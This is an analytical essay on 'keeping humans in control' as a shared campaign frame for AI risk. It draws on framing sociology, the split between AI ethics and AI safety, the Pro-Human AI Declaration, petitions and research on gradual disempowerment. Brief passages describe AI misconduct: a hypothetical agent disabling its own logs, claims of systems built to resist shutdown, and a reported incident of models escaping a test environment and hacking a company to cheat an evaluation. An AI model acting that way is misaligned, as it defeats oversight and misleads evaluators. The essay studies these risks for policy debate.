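# "Keeping humans in control" as a shared frame for AI risk

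## What "in control" can mean, and what a frame does

"Keeping humans in control" is a common way to state what people want from the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Campaigners use it in texts such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, lawmakers write versions of it into statutes, and AI companies publicly commit to it. They have different dangers in mind. Some worry about present harms from AI, such as unfair decisions, scams, surveillance and harm to children. Others worry about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

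People disagree about whether one phrase can serve both worries. Some think they are the same problem at different scales. Others think the phrase is useful because it is broad, which wins supporters whom talk of extinction would put off. Critics answer that catastrophic risk tends to drop out of such a broad message, and some object that the word "humans" obscures the question of which humans have control. Judging between these views requires a clear account of what control can mean, and some sociological theory about how movements present their causes.

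### Three kinds of human control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on "loss of control" and found that even long discussions of the subject do not first establish what control is. The paper defines it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". On this account, control has levels, and someone can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. In the same situation, one group may also be in control while another has lost it. A claim that "humans" are in control therefore means little unless it specifies which humans and what they control. In debates about AI, what they control is usually a decision, a system, or the course of a whole society.

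*Control over a decision* is a person's power to check, overrule or refuse one automated decision. A caseworker in a welfare office whose software recommends stopping a family's benefits has this control if she can look into the case and reject the recommendation. The family also has some control if they can insist that a person decide. The caseworker can lose her control even if nobody takes it away. If she has two minutes per file, sees a risk score without the facts behind it, or must explain every disagreement to a manager, she will mostly approve what the software recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. The remedies are ordinary administrative ones: more time, the underlying facts, the authority to disagree, and a right of appeal. Lawmakers usually introduce these remedies as human oversight, a legal and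 organisational duty to have people monitor an AI system and step in when needed.

*Control over a system* is the power of the people who build or run an AI system to direct, correct and stop it. Suppose a company sets a software agent to work on its servers and the agent switches off its own activity logs. The engineers still have control if they notice and can shut down and retrain the agent. When AI safety researchers write of "loss of control", they usually mean that this power has failed. Chin and colleagues cite a typical definition by Somani and colleagues (2025), in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all address some version of this danger in their safety policies. Restoring this kind of control is an engineering job that requires better monitoring, dependable ways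 of halting a system, and alignment, which means making a system's goals match the ones its makers intend. The greatest worry is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, because it might defeat both the monitoring and the off-switch. Many people who fear superintelligence would prefer that nobody build it yet.

*Control over society's course* is people's collective power to steer and reverse what happens to their institutions and their future. They exercise it as voters, workers, customers and members of a culture, and no single office holds it. They could lose it suddenly, if a misaligned AI system seized power, or slowly. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over the work that kept economies, cultures and states responsive to people. For instance, a government funded by taxes on automated firms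 instead of wages depends less on its population's goodwill. The paper's proposed remedies include estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much of it, and strengthening people's remaining influence. An off-switch would not help much against gradual disempowerment, because no particular system is malfunctioning.

People can have one of these powers without having the others. An insurer may fully control its claims software, so that it refuses exactly the claims the insurer wants refused, while patients and even staff have no say over any single refusal. Caseworkers across a country may keep a real veto over benefit decisions while a laboratory loses control of an experimental system. And the public could lose influence over society's direction even if every machine does what its owner wants. Chin and colleagues complain that writers often imply that losing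 control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, without making clear how. They add that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it.

Chin and colleagues' account of how control fails applies to all three. They argue that anyone in control must be able to set and reset goals, must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety. The parts of whatever the person or group in control relies on must also work toward roughly the same goals. The caseworker who sees only a score has lost the sensing part of the loop. Engineers whose agent acts faster than they can respond lack requisite variety. A public that can no longer set goals for its own economy doesn't meet the first requirement.

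This definition is so wide that it covers both a badly run benefits office and the end of human self-government, and someone who accepts it still has to decide how to weigh them. Under it, loss of control doesn't require anything close to superintelligence, and people have long lived with the potential for it. The verb "keep" is also a problem. Lee (2021), whom Chin and colleagues cite, argues that people never had control and so cannot lose it.

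### What a frame does

In sociology, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that sets out what the problem is, who is responsible and what to do about it. The idea comes mainly from Erving Goffman's 1974 book *Frame Analysis*, on how people make sense of events. Sociologists began applying it to social movements in the 1980s. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews that work and divides framing into three tasks.

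Diagnosis means identifying a problem and whom or what to blame for it. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about the blame. Benford found that peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s were bitterly divided over whether the threat came mainly from runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both of the superpowers.

The next part of a frame is the remedy, which sociologists call prognostic framing. American opponents of the death penalty split over the remedy into abolitionists, who wanted to end capital punishment, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time.

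The remaining task is motivational framing, the call to act. Benford's disarmament research found a problem for anyone who campaigns against a catastrophe. When activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they weakened their own sense that they could do anything about it, and they kept going by appealing to duty.

Measured against these tasks, "keep humans in control" gives a clear remedy, or at least the outcome a remedy should produce, but very little diagnosis. A listener can blame a disobedient machine, a careless employer or a company with too much power and still agree with the phrase. Strategic ambiguity is the term for leaving wording open on purpose so that people who disagree can support the same statement.

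Movements also adjust their frames to reach people who do not yet support them. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, 1986) identifies four ways they do this, drawing on field research in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. In frame bridging, a movement links up with people who already hold similar views but have no connection with it. In amplification, it dramatises a value its audience holds, and in transformation, it tries to replace an old understanding with a new one. In frame extension, the one that bears on AI, it widens its message to include the concerns of people it wants to recruit. A group founded to prevent human extinction does this if it starts to campaign about chatbots and children.

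Gerhards and Rucht, who studied West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s, hypothesised that extending a frame to cover more problems can help it address more social groups and so mobilise more people. The problems must, however, be "plausibly connected to one another". Activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund made that connection well enough to link their cause with those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups.

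Benford and Snow's account of why some frames catch on suggests the same conclusion. They propose that people respond more readily to a frame that fits their everyday experience, that they can match to events in the world, and that comes from speakers they find credible. Many people have had a request refused by an automated system, but nobody has lived through the loss of a civilisation to AI. If the theory is right, the everyday meaning of human control should be easier to promote, though Benford and Snow present much of this as hypothesis.

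Extending a frame to more concerns makes it vaguer about each of them, and members who joined for the original cause tend to notice. Benford's work on disarmament and McCallion and Maines's study of a reform movement in the Catholic Church both found that extension set off quarrels within the movement over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Founders who invite new people in also cannot count on controlling what the message means, because members can extend the frame themselves. In Babb's study of the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, constituents extended the frame in a direction that leaders found unpalatable, and instability followed.

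Sometimes a movement narrows its frame instead. Lavine, Cobb and Roussin (2017), in *When Saying Less Is Something New*, followed the United Auto Workers through bargaining rounds in 1945–46 and 1949–50 to show how a union can deliberately leave things out, which they call frame contraction. This matters for the argument about AI because a missing concern looks the same from outside whether campaigners dropped it on purpose or lost track of it.

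A few frames become broad enough for several movements to state their own grievances in them. Snow and Benford named these master frames in 1992. They later objected that researchers were using the term for the main message of any single organisation. The two differ because a slogan that works for one group may be useless to another. A frame's breadth affects which movements can use it. According to Noonan's research on Chile, the left's master frame in the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with working-class issues and did not accommodate feminism, whereas the call for a "return to democracy" in the 1980s did.

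Rights are the familiar American example of a shared frame. The civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s demanded equal rights for Black citizens, and campaigners for women, disabled people, and gay and lesbian Americans later presented their own grievances as a denial of rights. Each movement specified which right it meant and who was withholding it. The movements did not merge, and support for one did not automatically extend to the next; a voter could back wheelchair access as a right and still oppose same-sex marriage. Opponents could also share the frame, as in the abortion dispute, where one side spoke of a right to life and the other of a right to choose. The frame needed more than persuasion to prevail. Valocchi, whose study Benford and Snow summarise, traced its victory inside the civil rights movement to who controlled the funding, whom political elites favoured, and which organisations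 those elites repressed.

By this standard, "humans in control" would be a master frame only if distinct movements each used it to express their own grievance. Even then, the case of rights suggests that any one of those grievances might gain little from sharing the frame.

### The quarrel since 2023

Much of the demand for a shared frame comes from a public dispute that began in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), they asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" and said that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions. The signatories were already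 combining two complaints, that humanity might lose control of its future and that a few people currently controlled it.

Four researchers whose work the letter cited objected within days. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they described the harms of AI as "real and present" and traced them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters'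 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

A second statement followed two months later. It was one sentence long and ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed among its signatories the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, alongside more than 350 others. Altman and Hassabis ran two of the leading AI companies.

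The two sides wanted some of the same measures but disagreed, in framing terms, mostly over the diagnosis. They differed on whether to fear a powerful machine or the people deploying machines, and on whose concern deserved attention first.

Research is split in the same way, between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which found that researchers connect mainly with others in their own field and that the links between the two fields are fragile. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes the split as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. Each camp therefore has reason to fear that it will lose out if the other succeeds.

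Separating work on present harms from work on future catastrophes hurts both. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if people reserved the word "safety" for catastrophic harms from future systems. Research on present harms would automatically lose priority, experts on those harms would have no seat in political discussions of safety, and AI developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. The last of these should worry people concerned about extinction as much as anyone, since they need effective regulation too.

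It is less clear how far the camps should come together. *Mind the Gap!* argues for integration through shared research programmes and venues. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* is more doubtful. It distinguishes between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and raises the possibility that communities and worldviews are better left apart, because forcing them together would dilute the value of independent lines of inquiry. Given this disagreement, a common phrase is attractive because people can campaign on it together without settling which risk is greater or joining each other's institutions. But if they never agree on what they are asking for, a government could satisfy the phrase by giving every caseworker a veto while doing nothing about the development of superintelligence.

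Whether that happens is an empirical question, and framing researchers have a poor record on such questions. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, conceded that he and his colleagues had failed to show that frames affect mobilisation. They tended to start with a movement that had succeeded and credit the messages its activists had used. They lacked studies of framings that failed. An argument about AI could easily make the same mistake. If a poll found a large majority for human control, campaigners might credit the phrase, although the respondents may all have been thinking of the caseworker.

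A better test is whether "keeping humans in control" wins support that a narrower message, about extinction or about unfair decisions, would not have won. The test should also cover whether these supporters still take the phrase to include catastrophe, and so also back measures against losing control of AI systems and of society's course.

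## The campaigns that ask people to keep humans in control

The campaigns of 2026 had a narrower predecessor. On 22 October 2025, hundreds of public figures from across the political spectrum called for a ban on work that could lead to superintelligence, as Semafor reported in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the group behind the 2023 pause letter, organised them. Its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that companies will develop superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports doing so.

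The scientific condition concerns control over a system, while the public one concerns control over society's course, because it would let people refuse the technology even if its makers could control it. The statement is clearly not about benefit decisions or hiring software. FLI's preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, but the signatories make a single demand.

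The supporters were still varied. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Some gave reasons that had little to do with extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies". More than 100,000 people signed within three weeks.

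Several of these names also appear on the broader texts of 2026. A call for a plain ban on superintelligence had already brought Bannon and Rice together, so the language of human control may not be the reason they came together.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI and its allies wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) over several workshops and settled the text at a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reports in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people came. They included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and progressive organisers, and did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

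FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate views tended to dominate such events because of the companies' size and money. Excluding the industry was a change of approach. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all backed an earlier set of FLI principles, written at a conference in Asilomar in 2017.

Every position in the Declaration won the approval of at least 94% of the people at the meeting. The figure is less impressive because the Future of Life Institute chose the guests and most of the principles are only a sentence or two long. But the guests included both sides of the quarrel described earlier. The institute's list of participants includes people from groups that work mainly on catastrophe, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from groups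 that work on civil liberties and privacy, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The conservative Heritage Foundation also sent people. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, wrote in his entry that the tensions between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" were "counterproductive for both sides".

Organisations could attend without endorsing the principles. The Future of Life Institute published a list of endorsers alongside its *New Poll* (2026), a survey in which large majorities of likely American voters backed the principles. In April 2026 the list included neither the ACLU nor the Heritage Foundation.

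FLI released the text on 4 March 2026. Its announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the number of principles as 33. Some reports, such as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), give 34, probably because a draft repeated the principle on honest claims about AI capabilities.

The principles fall under five themes: human control, concentrated power, the human experience, personal liberty and agency, and the accountability of AI companies. The principles would require companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users before release and to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Courts could not treat an AI system as a legal person. Executives could face criminal penalties if their products caused catastrophic harm, or if they were responsible for prohibited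 systems aimed at children.

The theme "Keeping Humans in Charge" contains seven principles. The first begins "Humanity must remain in control", which most naturally refers to the course of society. Its next sentence is about decisions, and says humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A hospital that lets software decide which patients to see first has made that choice, so it complies. The third principle prohibits developing superintelligence. Compliance would require every developer in every country to hold back, regardless of what the hospital delegates to software.

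The principle between these two is that people should have the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". Both a caseworker and an engineer could rely on it. The remaining four principles mostly concern control over a system. They require an off-switch for powerful AI, outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems, and accurate claims about what AI can do. They also rule out designs that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction.

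Most of the Declaration's principles on society's course are under a different theme, "Avoiding Concentration of Power". There the signatories want democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work and civic life, and they oppose any development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". These principles bear most directly on gradual disempowerment, and someone who read only the theme about humans in charge would miss them.

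The Declaration keeps the ban on superintelligence from the 30-word statement of October 2025, but as one item in a long list and in a somewhat weaker form. The statement's condition for lifting the ban was a scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely and controllably. The Declaration requires a consensus only that this *can* happen, which is easier to satisfy because a safe method might exist without every company using it. The drafters may not have intended the difference. More importantly, the Declaration does not rank its demands. A legislature could pass the rules on labels and children, ignore superintelligence, and reasonably claim to have adopted much of the document.

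The signatories are not strictly bound to any of it, since in the version published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A call for human control doesn't by itself explain what is going wrong. That explanation is in the preamble, which only FLI put its name to. It describes the problem as a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles.

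FLI uses this idea of replacement to connect everyday complaints with superintelligence. Max Tegmark, its co-founder, told Dawn that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, recounts a similar argument from Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, who opened the New Orleans meeting. Aguirre said that companies increasingly present AI as a substitute for human labour, not just as a tool for connection or even intimacy, and that the race to superintelligence is a race for power. In his view, controlled AI may give its owners power, but superintelligence would tend to absorb that power. The connection is plausible enough to build a campaign on, but it leaves out cases where AI replaces no one, such as a scammer using it to imitate a relative's voice.

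By December 2026 the Declaration had 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The individuals include Bengio, Bannon and Rice. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, also signed, although FLI had kept the industry out of the drafting. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen, Parents RISE! and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators about superintelligence. The total of 313 deserves some caution because the April list included small businesses with no obvious connection to AI policy, and several names appeared on it twice.

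The larger organisations are a better guide to whether the Declaration works as a master frame. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, added its own statement to the Declaration. In it, the institute supports the "spirit" of the principles, affirms the need for the five themes by title, and sets out eight policies, including collective bargaining, copyright, training, and a voice for workers in AI research. None of the eight concerns superintelligence. The institute also warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable, a dispute more with employers than with AI laboratories.

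Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, described the alliance in tactical terms. Her union worked on the draft, although she could not attend the meeting. By Nguyen's account, the union could have pressed lawmakers on child safety alone, but a coalition with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives would worry them more. That is a good reason to join, but it does not commit the teachers to using any of their own influence to push for a superintelligence ban.

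### What petition signers are asked to support

The Declaration is too long for most people to read before signing, so the public petitions use shorter versions. Most come from Ekō, a campaigning organisation that claims 23 million members and whose director took part in the New Orleans meeting. Ekō wants a million signatures to deliver to policymakers and company executives.

The shortest version is Ekō's *The Human Statement*, a petition whose demand is "Powerful AI must remain under meaningful human control". Ekō breaks this into three points: people should be able to understand AI, people should be able to guide and override it, and AI should be accountable to those it affects. The petition links to the full Declaration but does not itself mention superintelligence or a ban. Ekō asks people to pass the petition on to three others, and in September 2026 it reported 340,000 signatures.

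Two other versions use only the titles of the five themes. In *Pro Human Declaration*, Ekō blames "tech billionaires" for trying to keep AI unregulated, and complains of surveillance, addicted children and propaganda. An August 2026 Change.org petition, *Sign If You Agree*, begins with people's right to control how technology companies use their data, then moves on to how doctors diagnose patients, how children learn and who gets hired. A reader would reasonably take "Keep Humans in Charge" there to mean keeping people in charge of decisions like these.

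Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) starts with concerns much closer to catastrophe. It compares AI with nuclear plants, which have shutdown protocols, and with aircraft, which have manual overrides. Ekō claims that some of the most powerful systems now in development are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped", but doesn't name one. Yet when it describes the future it wants, it refers to human control "of the decisions that shape our lives" rather than control over AI systems.

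One version of that page does include the superintelligence ban. It reproduces the Declaration's preamble and all seven principles on keeping humans in charge. But the statement people sign is the same as on the version without the principles, and it contains neither the ban nor the word "control". Signers support a future in which AI serves humanity and call on governments and companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships", hold powerful AI companies accountable and invest in useful technology.

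Ekō still mentions catastrophe. *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) says that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out" and that lawmakers need a mandate to protect people from "runaway AI", but it proposes no specific measure that would do this.

None of these pages includes the ban in the sentence that people sign. Some signers endorse the Declaration by name, and so endorse the ban indirectly, but they would have to follow a link to find that out. Ekō also gives a single total, 340,000, without specifying which wording people saw. The October 2025 statement had fewer signatures, but each was certainly for a ban. Ekō's total is good evidence that many people will sign a call for human control of AI, but weak evidence about what they think should happen to superintelligence.

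A short petition can ask for human control of AI and still include the larger demand for a pause. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), addressed to the European Union's institutions and member states, makes six demands. One is "Keep humans in control of AI", which WeMove explains as not letting AI "make important decisions or take dangerous actions on its own". Another is that the EU should lead efforts towards a temporary pause on the most powerful AI until there is a draft global treaty. Because the pause is a separate demand, people can see that they are supporting both.

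### Team Human

Team Human is a campaign by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. It tries to reach people through online video creators, as others in AI safety had already begun to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an effort to persuade the public that superintelligence could end human civilisation, which included sponsored social media posts, partnerships with YouTube stars such as Hank Green, and an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators.

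Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* has a broader appeal than that drive. Its questions to readers start with how much of the internet has to be fake, move on to scams, deepfakes, artists competing with copies of themselves, and children raised by algorithms, and end with AI-designed pandemics, killer robots and human extinction. The campaign presents these problems together as reasons to think that AI is developing too fast, but doesn't argue that they share a cause.

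Team Human's demand is much narrower than its list of harms. People who sign the statement "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". The plan is to track and guard the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, much as governments track the ingredients of nuclear and biological weapons. The United States, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did. Team Human also adopts the October 2025 statement's position that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead.

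Three creators explain on the campaign's page why they signed. The creator of Joseph's Machines, a channel with 7.7 million subscribers, cites a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on an evaluation. He adds, "I don't want to wait and see what more powerful systems might do." This is a worry about control over AI systems, and a slowdown is a direct response to it.

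Lindsay Nikole gives a different reason: "I signed to protect the environment." She is also concerned about critical thinking and creativity. A slowdown might help the environment if it meant building fewer data centres, but that would be a side effect of a plan designed around dangerous capabilities. Jenny Hoyos wrote, "I signed because I want to fight against misinformation created by AI." The plan is poorly suited to that goal, because existing tools can already produce convincing fakes and an agreement to delay more powerful AI would leave those tools in use. The plan also has no measures for labelling or removing fake material.

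Team Human lets people bring almost any complaint about AI, but everyone signs the same request for a slowdown. Ekō's shorter petitions make a broader request, such as for AI that people can understand and override. If a government answered Team Human with a law on deepfakes, the campaign could use its own statement to show that people had signed for something else. Ekō would find that harder to show with its petition. But Team Human's approach also has a weakness, because Hoyos and others who share her concern might be content with the deepfake law.

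Team Human advertises creators with a combined 300 million-plus subscribers, of whom Mark Rober has the most, with 83 million. That total indicates how many people the campaign might reach, though it counts some people more than once because the channels' audiences overlap. Subscribing to Rober's videos also doesn't indicate a view on AI. The campaign does not show how many people have signed, although it promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

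### Humans in Control

Humans in Control is trying to build a volunteer network that will last longer than a petition campaign. Vael Gates, who had worked on bringing people into technical AI safety, founded it in January 2026. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, became its executive director. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit teams of their own, especially in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. The organisation hopes that whoever wins that election will take executive action on AI in early 2029.

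Its work is based on three ground rules: AI should help people instead of replacing them, companies and governments should be answerable for the harm AI does, and "We should not build AI we cannot control." Despite the organisation's name, only the last rule is about control, meaning control over a system. The first is mainly about people's place in work and society, and the second is about liability. The organisation's volunteers talk to the public about jobs, data centres, child safety, scams and surveillance as well as catastrophic risk.

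Humans in Control has a far more specific long-term goal, a verifiable international agreement under which no company or country can develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that it can be controlled. This resembles the ban proposed in October 2025 but does not separately require public consent, so it would allow a superintelligence that most people did not want if its makers could control it.

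This is frame extension, and the organisation is unusually open about its dangers. In an announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, it concedes that people may care about current harms without wanting to organise around loss of control. It responds by teaching volunteers how the two connect. It also fears that volunteers will campaign for policies that do nothing about the risks it was founded to reduce, and it relies on training, community agreements and clear core messages to prevent this. It is unknown whether these measures work, and the organisation thinks it is too early to judge even whether its volunteers will stay.

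Humans in Control presents itself differently to different audiences. On LessWrong, it calls an international agreement on superintelligence its "north star". Its donation page offers to protect "children, families, communities, and future generations", asks for transparency and accountability, and promises to ensure that "humanity remains in control of AI's future", but mentions neither superintelligence nor the agreement. Fundraising appeals are short and omit a lot, and the goal is public. But a donor who gave because of the line about shielding children from harmful content may not realise that the money is also meant to help achieve a treaty on superintelligence.

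The table compares the demands that would oblige governments or companies to act, which are often hard to guess from the slogan.

| Campaign | Slogan or key phrase | Binding demand | Meaning of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Over systems and society's course |
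| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | "Keeping Humans in Charge" | 33 unranked principles, including a conditional ban on superintelligence | All three |
| Ekō, *The Human Statement* | "Powerful AI must remain under meaningful human control" | No specific measure; AI should be understandable, overridable and accountable | Over decisions or systems, depending on the reader |
| WeMove Europe | "Keep humans in control of AI" | Proof of safety before release, and a temporary pause until there is a draft treaty | Over decisions and systems |
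| Team Human | "Keep Humans in Control of AI" | A global slowdown through international agreements | Over systems and society's course |
| Humans in Control | "We should not build AI we cannot control" | A verifiable international agreement on superintelligence | Over systems |

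## The view that small and large losses of control are one problem

The best defence of a campaign to keep humans in control of both benefit decisions and superintelligence is that these seemingly separate causes are connected. On this view, every office, firm and ministry that hands its judgement to software gives up some control over decisions, and enough of these small losses add up to people losing control over society's course. The phrase "keeping humans in control" would then be broad because it describes a single, broad problem.

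Many people who work on AI risk have assumed that small and large losses of control are separate problems. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the remark as an example of how people usually separate such risks from social ones, and argues that the separation is a mistake.

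### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the connection. It starts by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also serve people without anyone intending it, because they depend on human work and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence may matter more than elections, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

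In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas benefit from providing it, and because customers earn money through useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, workers may have no comparable jobs to move to. As wages shrink, people can buy less, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

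People can lose control without any company intending it, because a company that keeps people checking every decision will fall behind a competitor that does not. This can start even before AI is good enough to do a job, since students and employers will stop investing in skills they expect it to replace.

States could come to need people less in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and can therefore pay less attention to its citizens. Governments also depend on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order, and on officials, who use discretion in applying the law. Automated surveillance, weapons and administration would remove these checks. Elections might well continue, but the winners would rely on AI to advise them on what laws to pass, how to write them and what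 the existing law means.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. That protection weakens if AI systems produce and spread ideas among themselves. The paper's early example is minor. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an erratic personality called Sydney, which became famous online and so entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even other companies' models behave like Sydney.

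Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one, because people who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in the others. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing wealth on changing laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. By the time most people wanted to reverse the process, they might lack the money, political power and shared information to do it.

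In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may for a while be richer than they are today but have little say over where the economy or the state is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, and that all of this could happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

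This is an argument from incentives and historical comparison, as the title of the conference version, *Position* (2025), indicates. It does not measure how much influence people have lost so far, though the paper proposes finding ways to do so as one of its research tasks.

### Collapse and dependence

Kasirzadeh also connects everyday harms to catastrophe, but in a different way. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which she calls *decisive*, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or does damage from which humanity cannot recover. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible turns all available resources, including people, into paperclips. Her alternative is *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

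Her scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with more trust and a sounder economy might have recovered from the same blackout.

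Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

The phrase "humans in control" fits Kulveit and colleagues' account better than Kasirzadeh's. For Kulveit and colleagues, the danger is the loss of control itself, with or without a crash, whereas for Kasirzadeh it is that society becomes fragile, and loss of control is only one of several causes. Her paper is more useful to a campaigner who wants to connect deepfakes with catastrophe, though "loss of resilience" might describe that connection more accurately than "loss of control".

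A third version comes from writers concerned mainly with national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes a passage on the "erosion of control". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind Team Human, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, so this concern extends beyond the industry's critics.

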